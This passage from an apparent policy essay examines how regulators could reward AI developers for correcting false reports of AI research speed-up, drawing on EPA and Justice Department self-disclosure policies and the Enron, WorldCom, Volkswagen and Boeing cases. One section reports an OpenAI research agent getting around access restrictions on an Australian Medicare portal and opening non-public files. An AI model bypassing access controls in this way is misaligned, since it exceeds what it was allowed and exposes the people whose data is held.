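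An informant might also wait for the award to grow. If each false quarterly summary counts as a separate violation, an employee whose award is a percentage of the penalties could multiply it by keeping quiet for a year. The SEC deals with this by cutting awards for unreasonable delay. An award that started at a fixed amount and shrank with each further summary she knew to be false would give her a stronger reason to report the first one.

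## Credit for correcting a false report

A developer may file a report and later discover that it was wrong. Suppose it tells the state in October that AI makes its research 1.3 times as fast. In November, an engineer finds that the usage logs behind the figure omit five weeks of work with the newest model. With those weeks included, the figure is 1.8. Everyone believed the 1.3 figure was correct in October, so the good-faith exception may well protect that report.

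Correcting the false report is risky. The company would give the state a document showing that the earlier figure was false, and courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. The Attorney General might ask how a careful company could lose five weeks of logs. The higher figure could also bring closer supervision. If the company keeps quiet, probably nobody will notice. The state bans cover *making* a false statement, and a company could argue that leaving an old one uncorrected isn't making a new one. It couldn't argue that if it repeated the 1.3 figure in January.

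### A smaller but certain fine

Regulators can make correction more attractive by charging less for it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard model of deterrence. If an offender who stays silent has a probability p of paying a fine F, it will report itself for a certain fine r as long as

r ≤ p × F.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule. The regulator investigates a tenth of all companies, finds any violation at the companies it investigates, and fines each offender it catches $10 million. An offender that stays silent therefore expects to pay $1 million. If the regulator charges just under $1 million to companies that report themselves, all 100 offenders do better by coming forward. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence. But the regulator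 now needs to investigate only a tenth of the remaining 900 companies, so it conducts 90 investigations instead of 100. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they swap a small chance of a large fine for a certain but smaller one.

The regulator has to keep investigating the other 900, even though all of them are innocent in this example, because offenders come forward only when they could be caught if they stayed silent.

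For an AI developer, correcting a report has costs besides the reduced fine, r. If these other costs come to c, the developer will correct its report only if r + c ≤ p × F, where p is the chance of paying the full fine, F, if it stays silent. The hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion had a 6% chance of paying a $1.5 billion fine, so silence costs it $90 million on average. If the corrected figure would bring supervision costing $30 million, the developer will correct its report only if the reduced fine is $60 million or less. If the chance of paying falls to 1%, silence costs $15 million on average, which is less than the cost of supervision, so the developer will stay silent even if there is no fine for correcting the report.

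The honest company with the missing logs is even harder to persuade to correct its report, because it may owe no fine for the October report, and a discount would then be worth nothing to it. The law would need a separate penalty for knowingly leaving a material error uncorrected.

### Nine conditions for environmental violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered credit for self-reporting since the 1990s. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) splits a civil penalty into the economic benefit, which is what the company saved by breaking the rule, and a punitive part, whose size reflects the gravity of the violation. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the punitive part.

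| Condition | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | An environmental audit or compliance system found the violation |
| Voluntary discovery | The law, a permit or a settlement did not require the monitoring that found it |
| Prompt disclosure | It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery |
| Independence | It came forward before the government or a third party would probably have found the problem |
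| Correction | It fixed the violation, normally within 60 days of discovery, and remedied any harm |
| Prevention | It agreed to take steps against a recurrence |
| No repeats | The same facility had no closely related violation in the past three years |
| No excluded violation | It caused no serious harm or imminent danger and broke no existing order or settlement |
| Cooperation | It gave the EPA the necessary information and hid no evidence |

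A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets 75% off the punitive part of the penalty. Suppose a factory saved $5 million by delaying new equipment and would normally owe another $20 million as punishment. If its own audit found the problem, it might pay only the $5 million. If an employee found it by chance, the factory would pay $10 million. The EPA keeps the right to collect the economic benefit in both cases, because otherwise a company could profit from complying late.

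The 21 days start when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has or may have occurred. A company that isn't sure should disclose anyway and let the regulator decide. The EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that meets the last eight conditions in good faith, but individuals remain liable for their own crimes.

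According to EPA figures quoted in EHS Daily Advisor, nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused credit because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. In an early survey of users, 88% said they would use the policy again, but the survey didn't cover companies that found a violation and did not disclose it.

### The Justice Department's terms

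In March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted a single policy on corporate self-disclosure for all federal crimes except antitrust offences. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the department will normally decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports misconduct the department didn't know about, cooperates fully and remedies the misconduct. A company that narrowly misses these requirements can get a non-prosecution agreement and avoid charges if it keeps to the agreed terms.

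| | EPA | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 21 days from discovery | Reasonably prompt, which the company has to prove |
| The law already required the company to report | Still eligible if it found the violation voluntarily | Near miss |
| A whistleblower told the government first | Normally no credit | Still eligible if the company reports as soon as practicable, and within 120 days of the whistleblower's internal report |
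| Best outcome | No punitive penalty | No prosecution |
| Next best | 75% off the punitive part | Non-prosecution agreement, with 50% to 75% off the low end of the guideline fine |

Companies that qualify for neither of the department's two best outcomes can get at most 50% off.

The treatment of existing duties to disclose matters most for AI. A state that required developers to correct false reports might make them ineligible for the best federal outcome, since McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* lists a pre-existing obligation to disclose among the causes of a near miss. It's unclear whether a duty owed only to a state would count, because the National Law Review describes the obligation as one to disclose to the Justice Department. Disclosures made only to a regulator, such as a corrected report, generally do not qualify, though they may earn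 limited credit.

The EPA's approach suits AI reports better than the Justice Department's because it lets a government require corrections and still reward the company that looked for errors. The Justice Department's policy is also relevant only if someone may have committed a federal crime, and an honest mistake in a summary sent to Cal OES is not a federal crime.

### What prompts companies to disclose

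The best evidence on the EPA's policy comes from *Coerced Confessions* (2008), in which Jodi Short and Michael Toffel combined records of disclosures under the policy with data on inspections and enforcement. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Leniency and enforcement both seem to matter, as the model predicts.

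In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short compared disclosing facilities with similar ones that had not disclosed. The disclosers later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also moved inspections away from them, which the results suggest was reasonable. But companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have decided to improve, so the study can't show that disclosure itself caused the change.

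A third study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), followed industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, and less likely if they had poor compliance records. An AI regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a developer is trustworthy because it corrected one report, especially if it came forward just as an investigation approached.

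All these facilities faced a regulator with inspectors and a long record of enforcement, whereas California's office doesn't have to review the summaries it receives.

### No credit in the AI laws

The state AI laws have few provisions on corrections. Under the Illinois law, a developer "may file an amended report" if it learns more about a safety incident, so amending is optional. California's law has a similar clause. Neither clause applies to the internal-use summary. Illinois's rule on summaries does provide for "written updates, as appropriate", but the phrase may refer only to changes in the schedule.

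The closest thing to a duty to correct a false report is Illinois's rule on ownership statements. A developer must renew its statement after any material change, and the daily fine for false information can continue until the developer corrects it. The law doesn't put similar pressure on a developer to correct its account of catastrophic risk.

None of the three laws appears to contain a cure period (time to fix a violation before a penalty applies) or a fixed discount for coming forward. Fines depend on the violation's severity, up to a fixed maximum, so a court could treat a prompt correction as a reason for leniency, but a company can't count on that. New York could probably fill the gap by regulation. Its Department of Financial Services already requires banks and insurers that report a cyber incident to keep the department updated on material changes and new information, and the same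 duty would suit internal-use summaries.

### Thirty days after discovery

OpenAI's late notice to Australia shows why a deadline for corrections should run from discovery. The case involved a security breach rather than a false report, but the timing problem is the same. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that patient records were accessed, according to *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* in the Cyprus Mail (2026).

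Most reports date the breach to June 18, although KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives July 18. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of it on August 11 while reviewing earlier evaluation work. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1 and didn't mention the breach. OpenAI notified the government on September 10, 30 days after discovering the breach and 84 days after June 18.

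| Possible rule | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|
| 21 days from the breach | July 9 |
| 72 hours from discovery | August 14 |
| 21 days from discovery | September 1 |
| 21 days from the end of the company's investigation | Whenever the company finished, plus 21 days |

OpenAI could not have met a deadline of July 9, because it didn't yet know. A deadline that depends on the company's own investigation lets the company decide how long it has. Only the two deadlines that start at discovery are both achievable and outside the company's control. For incidents, Illinois starts its 72 hours when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

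Companies need time to investigate, and a hasty notice may be wrong. They can send a short warning first and the details later, as the EPA's separate deadlines for disclosure and correction allow. Without a firm deadline, an investigation can go on for a long time. JD Supra describes a company that reported a bribery scheme about 16 months after discovering it. Under an earlier version of its policy, the Justice Department decided this was not reasonably prompt.

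OpenAI also emailed the Australian notice to the wrong place, a public mailbox at Services Australia. The agency didn't report the breach to the national cybersecurity centre until September 15, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office didn't hear until the following weekend. A correction rule should therefore name the office that receives corrections and require it to acknowledge them.

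### A correction rule for speed-up reports

Estimates of a research speed-up will change often, usually for innocent reasons. A good rule would distinguish changes based on better evidence from changes based on evidence the company had all along. Suppose again that a developer reported a speed-up of 1.3 in October.

| What the company has found | What it files | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A trial in January gives 1.8 for the same period | Both figures in the next summary, with the reason for the change | None |
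| An engineer finds that the October logs were incomplete | A notice within 21 days and a new figure within 60 | No fine, but the company gives up what it gained from the error |
| The head of research had a memo with an estimate of 2.5 before she signed | The same, plus the memo | The company gives up its gain and pays a reduced fine; individuals remain liable |

If new evidence would lead to stricter supervision, the company should report it within 21 days instead of waiting for the next summary. The company's gain from a false report would usually be the cost of the supervision it avoided. That cost is hard to calculate, so the regulator could publish a fixed charge for each quarter in which the reported figure was too low.

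The 21 days should start when anyone who prepared the report, or supplied data or an estimate for it, has reasonable grounds to think it materially wrong. The EPA starts the period when any employee has such grounds, but an engineer who has never seen the report can't know that it contains an error. A company also shouldn't be able to delay the deadline by not telling its chief executive about the error.

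A timely correction should not by itself count as evidence that the original report was unreasonable. That protection should not extend to the logs and memos, which should remain available to investigators. The EPA opposes state laws that make companies' environmental audits privileged, because the privilege can hide evidence of serious violations.

### Correcting only once the lie has paid off

A developer could still try to exploit the rule. Suppose it knows in October that the speed-up is 2.5 but reports 1.3, which saves it $100 million by delaying supervision until its next model is out. In January it announces an "improved method" and reports 2.5.

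An unconditional amnesty for voluntary corrections would make lying much more attractive. A company that filed a false report and never corrected it would gain $100 million and pay an average fine of $90 million, leaving $10 million. If it could correct the report in January without a fine, it would keep nearly the whole $100 million.

Taking away the gain solves that problem, because a company that lies and then corrects its report gains nothing. But staying silent still earns it $10 million on average, so it has no reason to correct the report. If the chance of paying the fine rose from 6% to 7%, the company would lose $105 million on average by staying silent. It would then do better to correct the report, which would leave it as well off as if it had never lied.

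Any fine on top of the lost gain makes a company less likely to come forward. The EPA's 75% discount would reduce a $1.5 billion fine to $375 million. With the $100 million in lost gain, correcting the report would cost $475 million, and a company would do it only if its chance of paying the full fine was above about 32%. Until detection improves, a regulator that wants companies to confess has to keep the reduced fine very low. The fine could start low and rise with each further false summary, so that a company pays more if it waits.

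The regulator also has to check that the "improved method" is new. An auditor can look for the 2.5 estimate in October's board papers, budgets and sub-certificates. If she finds it there, the company concealed evidence and should be treated accordingly.

The EPA gives no credit for violations found through legally required monitoring, or for those the government was about to find. Under the same rule, an AI developer could rarely claim to have found an error independently if an auditor examines every report once a year. The rule for AI developers should therefore give credit for any error a developer reports before the auditor tells it which projects and records she will examine.

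## How certified reporting failed at Enron, WorldCom, Volkswagen and Boeing

Enron and WorldCom misstated their profits, Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and Boeing misled its regulator about a flight-control system. All four companies' reports had to pass review by auditors or officials. Long before the public found out, some employees at each company knew facts that could have corrected the record.

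### Enron's hedges with itself

Enron was an energy company in Houston. Its top executives and most of its directors signed its annual reports, because the SEC required these signatures well before Sarbanes-Oxley. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited and approved its accounts every year.

Enron owned stakes in other businesses and counted increases in their value as profit, but it didn't want to report losses when the stakes fell in value. A company can hedge against such losses by paying an outsider a fee to cover them. If a $100 million stake falls to $60 million, the outsider pays the company $40 million.

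Enron signed such contracts with entities called Raptors. Their supposed outside investor was a partnership run by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, and their main asset was Enron shares. If a stake lost $40 million, a Raptor would owe Enron $40 million, and Enron would record a gain that cancelled the loss. But the Raptor could pay only with shares that Enron had given it, so Enron still bore the loss itself.

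William Powers, a law school dean who led the Enron board's investigation, testified that the Raptors supplied $532 million of the company's $650 million in reported pre-tax earnings in the second half of 2000 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 107-773*).

The arrangement could work only while Enron's share price held up. When the shares and the investments both lost value, two of the Raptors could no longer pay. In March 2001, Enron avoided a charge of more than $500 million by giving the Raptors contracts for over $800 million more of its own stock. It ended the arrangement in September, announced a $544 million loss in October and went bankrupt in December.

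The accounting rules also let a company leave an entity off its books if an independent investor controlled the entity and put in as little as 3% of the value of its assets, so $3 million of outside money was enough for a $100 million entity. Enron failed even this test with an entity called Chewco and had to restate its accounts back to 1997. Powers pointed out that Enron could have kept some of its debt off its books by following the rules.

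Andersen had advised on the deals it audited. Enron paid the firm $5.7 million for work on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. An internal email from February 2001 suggests that Andersen was worried about how Enron disclosed these deals. A week later, the partner in charge told the audit committee of Enron's board that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures and would approve the accounts without reservations.

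Enron's directors had warnings too. Notes from a board committee meeting recorded that the Raptor plan "does not transfer economic risk". In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president, sent a memo warning about the accounts to Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive. According to a hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives, she met him again in October and urged him to restate the accounts, but nobody at Enron or Andersen addressed her concerns until Powers's report confirmed them in February 2002.

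The board did not investigate until newspaper reports, especially in the *Wall Street Journal*, forced it to. Until then, no one in charge had asked Fastow how much he had earned from the partnerships. The amount was at least $30 million.

Fastow received six years in prison, and former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling received 24, which a court later reduced to 14. A jury convicted Lay, but he died before sentencing and a judge vacated the conviction. Another jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned that verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its employees.

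### WorldCom's phone bills

WorldCom, a telephone company, used a simpler trick. It recorded some of its "line costs" as if they were equipment. These were the fees it paid other firms to carry calls over their lines, and they made up about half of its expenses. Accounting rules required WorldCom to subtract line costs from profit immediately, whereas a company that buys equipment for $100 million that will last ten years can subtract about $10 million a year.

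Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers joined WorldCom's board after the fraud and investigated it. In *Report of Investigation* (2003), they worked out what the company would have reported in the worst quarters without these transfers.

| Quarter | Reported pre-tax profit | Line costs moved | Result without the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2001 | $159 million | $560 million | Loss of $401 million |
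| October to December 2001 | $401 million | $841 million | Loss of $440 million |
| January to March 2002 | $240 million | $818 million | Loss of $578 million |

Including other manipulations, WorldCom's false or unsupported entries came to more than $9 billion. Finance chief Scott Sullivan directed them. His staff often made the entries weeks after a quarter had ended, in suspiciously round numbers. One, on July 17, 2001, was for exactly $560,000,000.

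Andersen also audited WorldCom. It relied mainly on the company's controls instead of testing many individual entries, and it told the board's audit committee that the controls over line costs were effective, according to a University of New Mexico case study. But Beresford and colleagues found hundreds of huge entries without proper support. WorldCom repeatedly refused to let Andersen into its computerised general ledger, where the transfers were visible, and altered some documents before handing them over. Andersen rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client but did not tell the audit committee about the rating or complain to it about the refusals.

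Many accountants at WorldCom knew or suspected that something was wrong. They had to adjust databases by hand to fit entries that hadn't gone through the normal process, and by late 2001 some were resisting and thinking about other jobs. Hardly anyone complained formally, because they feared being fired and few employers in Mississippi, where WorldCom had its headquarters, paid as well. Some told themselves that Sullivan, whom a magazine had called a "whiz kid", must have found a legitimate loophole.

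WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, uncovered the transfers in June 2002. They were poorly placed to find them because they reported mostly to Sullivan and seldom examined financial reports. A year earlier, the controller, David Myers, had told staff to keep the auditors out of the part of the accounting system that showed head-office adjustments. Sullivan tried to discourage the new review, but Cooper's team continued, and Myers admitted that he couldn't justify the entries. The audit committee then acted quickly, and the company disclosed the fraud within weeks.

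Chief executive Bernard Ebbers received 25 years in prison, and Sullivan, who testified against him, received five. Betty Vinson, an accountant who had made entries on her superiors' orders, received five months. The SEC obtained a $2.25 billion penalty against WorldCom but accepted $750 million in cash and shares because the company was bankrupt.

### Volkswagen's test mode

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA to sell a model in the United States. To get one, it submits emissions results from a laboratory test and describes any devices that change how the emissions controls work. Volkswagen's laboratory results were genuine, but it didn't disclose software that made its diesel cars much cleaner in the laboratory than on the road.

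According to the plea of Volkswagen engineer James Liang, reproduced by Derechos, he and his colleagues began designing a new engine in about 2006. They soon realised that it could not both satisfy customers and meet stricter American emissions limits, so they planned to cheat.

In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. If the readings matched the test, the car ran its emissions controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and the engine emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

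Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had hired them to show how clean American diesel cars were in normal use. In 2013 they connected portable analysers to the exhaust pipes of three cars and drove on ordinary roads, including a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
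|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

Both Volkswagens passed the standard test in a California state laboratory. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the analysers or the routes were to blame.

The researchers published their results in 2014 without knowing about the software. Volkswagen told regulators that the cause was technical and recalled the cars for a supposed repair. California officials tested repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the excess emissions, and in September 2015 it admitted using the software. The regulators got this admission by withholding a certificate that Volkswagen needed, without first proving that anyone had lied.

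Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims over about 590,000 cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen estimated its total cost at about €33 billion, according to Infostart's *Volkswagen-dízelbotrány* (2025). Most of the cost came from buying back cars and compensating owners.

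American judges sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, to seven years. In Germany, Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, received a 21-month suspended sentence and had to pay €1.1 million, as cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports. A German court convicted four other former managers of fraud in May 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison, but they have appealed.

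The court has suspended the case against former chief executive Martin Winterkorn because of his health. He denies criminal responsibility. A fifth fraud trial, with six defendants, opened more than 11 years after the scandal broke and has hearings scheduled until December 2028, according to the German report *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*.

An AI developer could similarly report a low research speed-up that held only under test conditions. Suppose the state accepts a trial held every March, on tasks announced in advance. The developer could give the participants an older model and release the new one to its staff in April. The result would be accurate, as Volkswagen's laboratory figures were, but would reveal little about research during the rest of the year. Choosing the dates and tasks after the work is done would make this harder.

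The parallel with Volkswagen ends there. No law limits a research speed-up the way one limited exhaust emissions, and nobody can measure a speed-up as directly as anyone with a car and an analyser can measure emissions.

### Boeing's employees and the regulator's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new aircraft type but doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so Congress lets it delegate some of the work to manufacturers. A manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, whom it pays and supervises, to check designs and approve many of them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA itself decides the questions it considers most important. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people at the time of the crashes, while the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

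The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, on the reading of a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

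Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, because it was selling the MAX as an update that existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed didn't learn how far Boeing had extended MCAS. Its report left the system out, and airlines' manuals and training then did too.

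Boeing also did not disclose a simulator test result. According to Business Jet Traveler, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, while federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four. ASIS International reports that the pilot considered the result "catastrophic". Boeing had also found that an alert for disagreement between two sensors did not work on about 80% of the aircraft, but it didn't tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash.

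The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the committee's report also criticises "conflicted representation" among Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA.

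Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But an international panel of aviation regulators had already concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it properly. Indonesian investigators also faulted the design and the missing information, along with maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency.

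The House report accepts that Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator result, but calls its failure to do so inexcusable and recommends a disclosure requirement. An AI developer that leaves a high speed-up estimate out of its summary could currently also argue that it had no legal duty to disclose the estimate.

Prosecutors tried only one person over the 737 MAX, Mark Forkner, who was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane and had dealt with the FAA's training group. In November 2016, after MCAS activated in a simulator in a way he hadn't expected, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Prosecutors argued that he then concealed what he had learned. His lawyers replied that the engineers hadn't told him about the change to MCAS, that he was describing a faulty simulator, and that Boeing was using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022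 a Texas jury acquitted him on all four fraud counts after deliberating for less than two hours.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed not to prosecute if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty.

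Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, and in May 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the new terms as a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million for safety and compliance. Prosecutors said a trial might end in acquittal and leave Boeing with no further punishment, as Yamat reports in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*.

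O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal failed to secure the necessary accountability. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on March 31, 2026. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complains in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court first called the families' challenge premature and then called it too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). No court has convicted Boeing or any of its employees over the crashes.

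Civil cases have continued. The same month, a Chicago jury ordered Boeing to pay nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who died in the second crash. In Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter's Death in Boeing Crash*, her mother objects that the trial "was not about accountability". Boeing had accepted responsibility for the crashes, so the jury decided only how much the company owed. Ryan (2026) reports in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that by September, payments from the $444.5 million fund were about to begin. Divided evenly, the fund comes to about $1.28 million for each person killed.

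### Where each chain broke

| | Enron | WorldCom | Volkswagen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Weak: 3% of outside money could keep an entity off the books | Sound: the entries broke a clear rule | Failed: software could recognise the test | Failed: it assumed that pilots would react within four seconds |
| Signer | Failed: executives signed false accounts | Failed: the finance chief directed the fraud | Failed: the company hid the software | Failed: Boeing admitted deceiving the FAA, though a jury acquitted the pilot |
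| Checker | Failed: Andersen had advised on the deals | Andersen failed; internal auditors succeeded late | The official test failed; road tests succeeded | Failed: the FAA relied on Boeing's employees and lacked key facts |
| Informant | A vice president warned the chief executive, who didn't fix the accounts | Many suspected, but almost all stayed silent | Engineers kept the secret for years | Test results and concerns stayed inside the company |
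| Sanction | Long prison terms after the collapse | Long prison terms; the company couldn't pay in full | Huge costs for the company; no verdict on its former chief executive | Fines and compensation, but no conviction |

The official auditor or regulator failed in all four cases, and access to the underlying evidence mattered more than official status. People with direct access to WorldCom's ledger and Volkswagen's exhaust found the problems without a confession. Andersen never got access to WorldCom's ledger, and the FAA never saw Boeing's simulator result.

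Events exposed the other two companies when Enron ran out of ways to hide its losses and Boeing's aircraft crashed. Similar events may never expose an understated research speed-up, because the developer can attribute a surprisingly capable model to a lucky discovery or a larger training run.

These cases can't show how often certification works, because they are all famous failures. Suppose 100 companies consider filing a false report. If certification deters 90 of them, there will be ten false reports to study, and if it deters none, there will be 100. Someone who examined only the false reports would find that certification had failed every time either way. The sample also leaves out undiscovered false reports, which may have succeeded for different reasons.

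### Would heavier penalties have prevented them?

Under American law, Volkswagen already risked civil penalties of up to $37,500 for each car with such software, or about $22 billion for 590,000 cars. But in 1998, seven makers of truck engines had settled similar accusations for only $83.4 million in civil penalties in total, though they also had to spend far more on cleaner engines. Volkswagen's engineers had little reason to expect the maximum penalty, or that anyone would test their cars on the road.

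The timing of the accounting frauds also counts against the claim. WorldCom moved another $818 million of line costs for the first quarter of 2002, after Enron's bankruptcy had shown how such a fraud could end. HealthSouth's executives continued their fraud after Congress had created a 20-year maximum sentence for willfully certifying false accounts. People who have already committed a serious fraud have a strong reason to continue, because stopping may expose it and a longer sentence makes confessing even less attractive.

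Heavier penalties might have deterred some of these people, and nobody can observe the frauds that Ebbers's 25-year prison sentence has since prevented. But WorldCom's junior accountants were weighing a remote chance of prison against a strong chance of losing their jobs immediately. Giving them someone outside Sullivan's control to report to would have changed that choice more than a doubled prison sentence would have.

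The case for larger fines is strongest at Boeing. Prosecutors set its first fine at $243.6 million, based on what it had saved by avoiding full simulator training. If Boeing had expected a one-in-three chance of being caught, the fine would have had to exceed about $731 million to outweigh that saving.

Even that might not have changed much, because the crashes cost Boeing many billions of dollars and its managers evidently didn't expect them. A longer maximum sentence wouldn't have helped against Forkner either, because the jury acquitted him. If the law had required Boeing to give the FAA the results of every simulator test of MCAS, withholding the 10-second result would have been a violation regardless of what Forkner knew.
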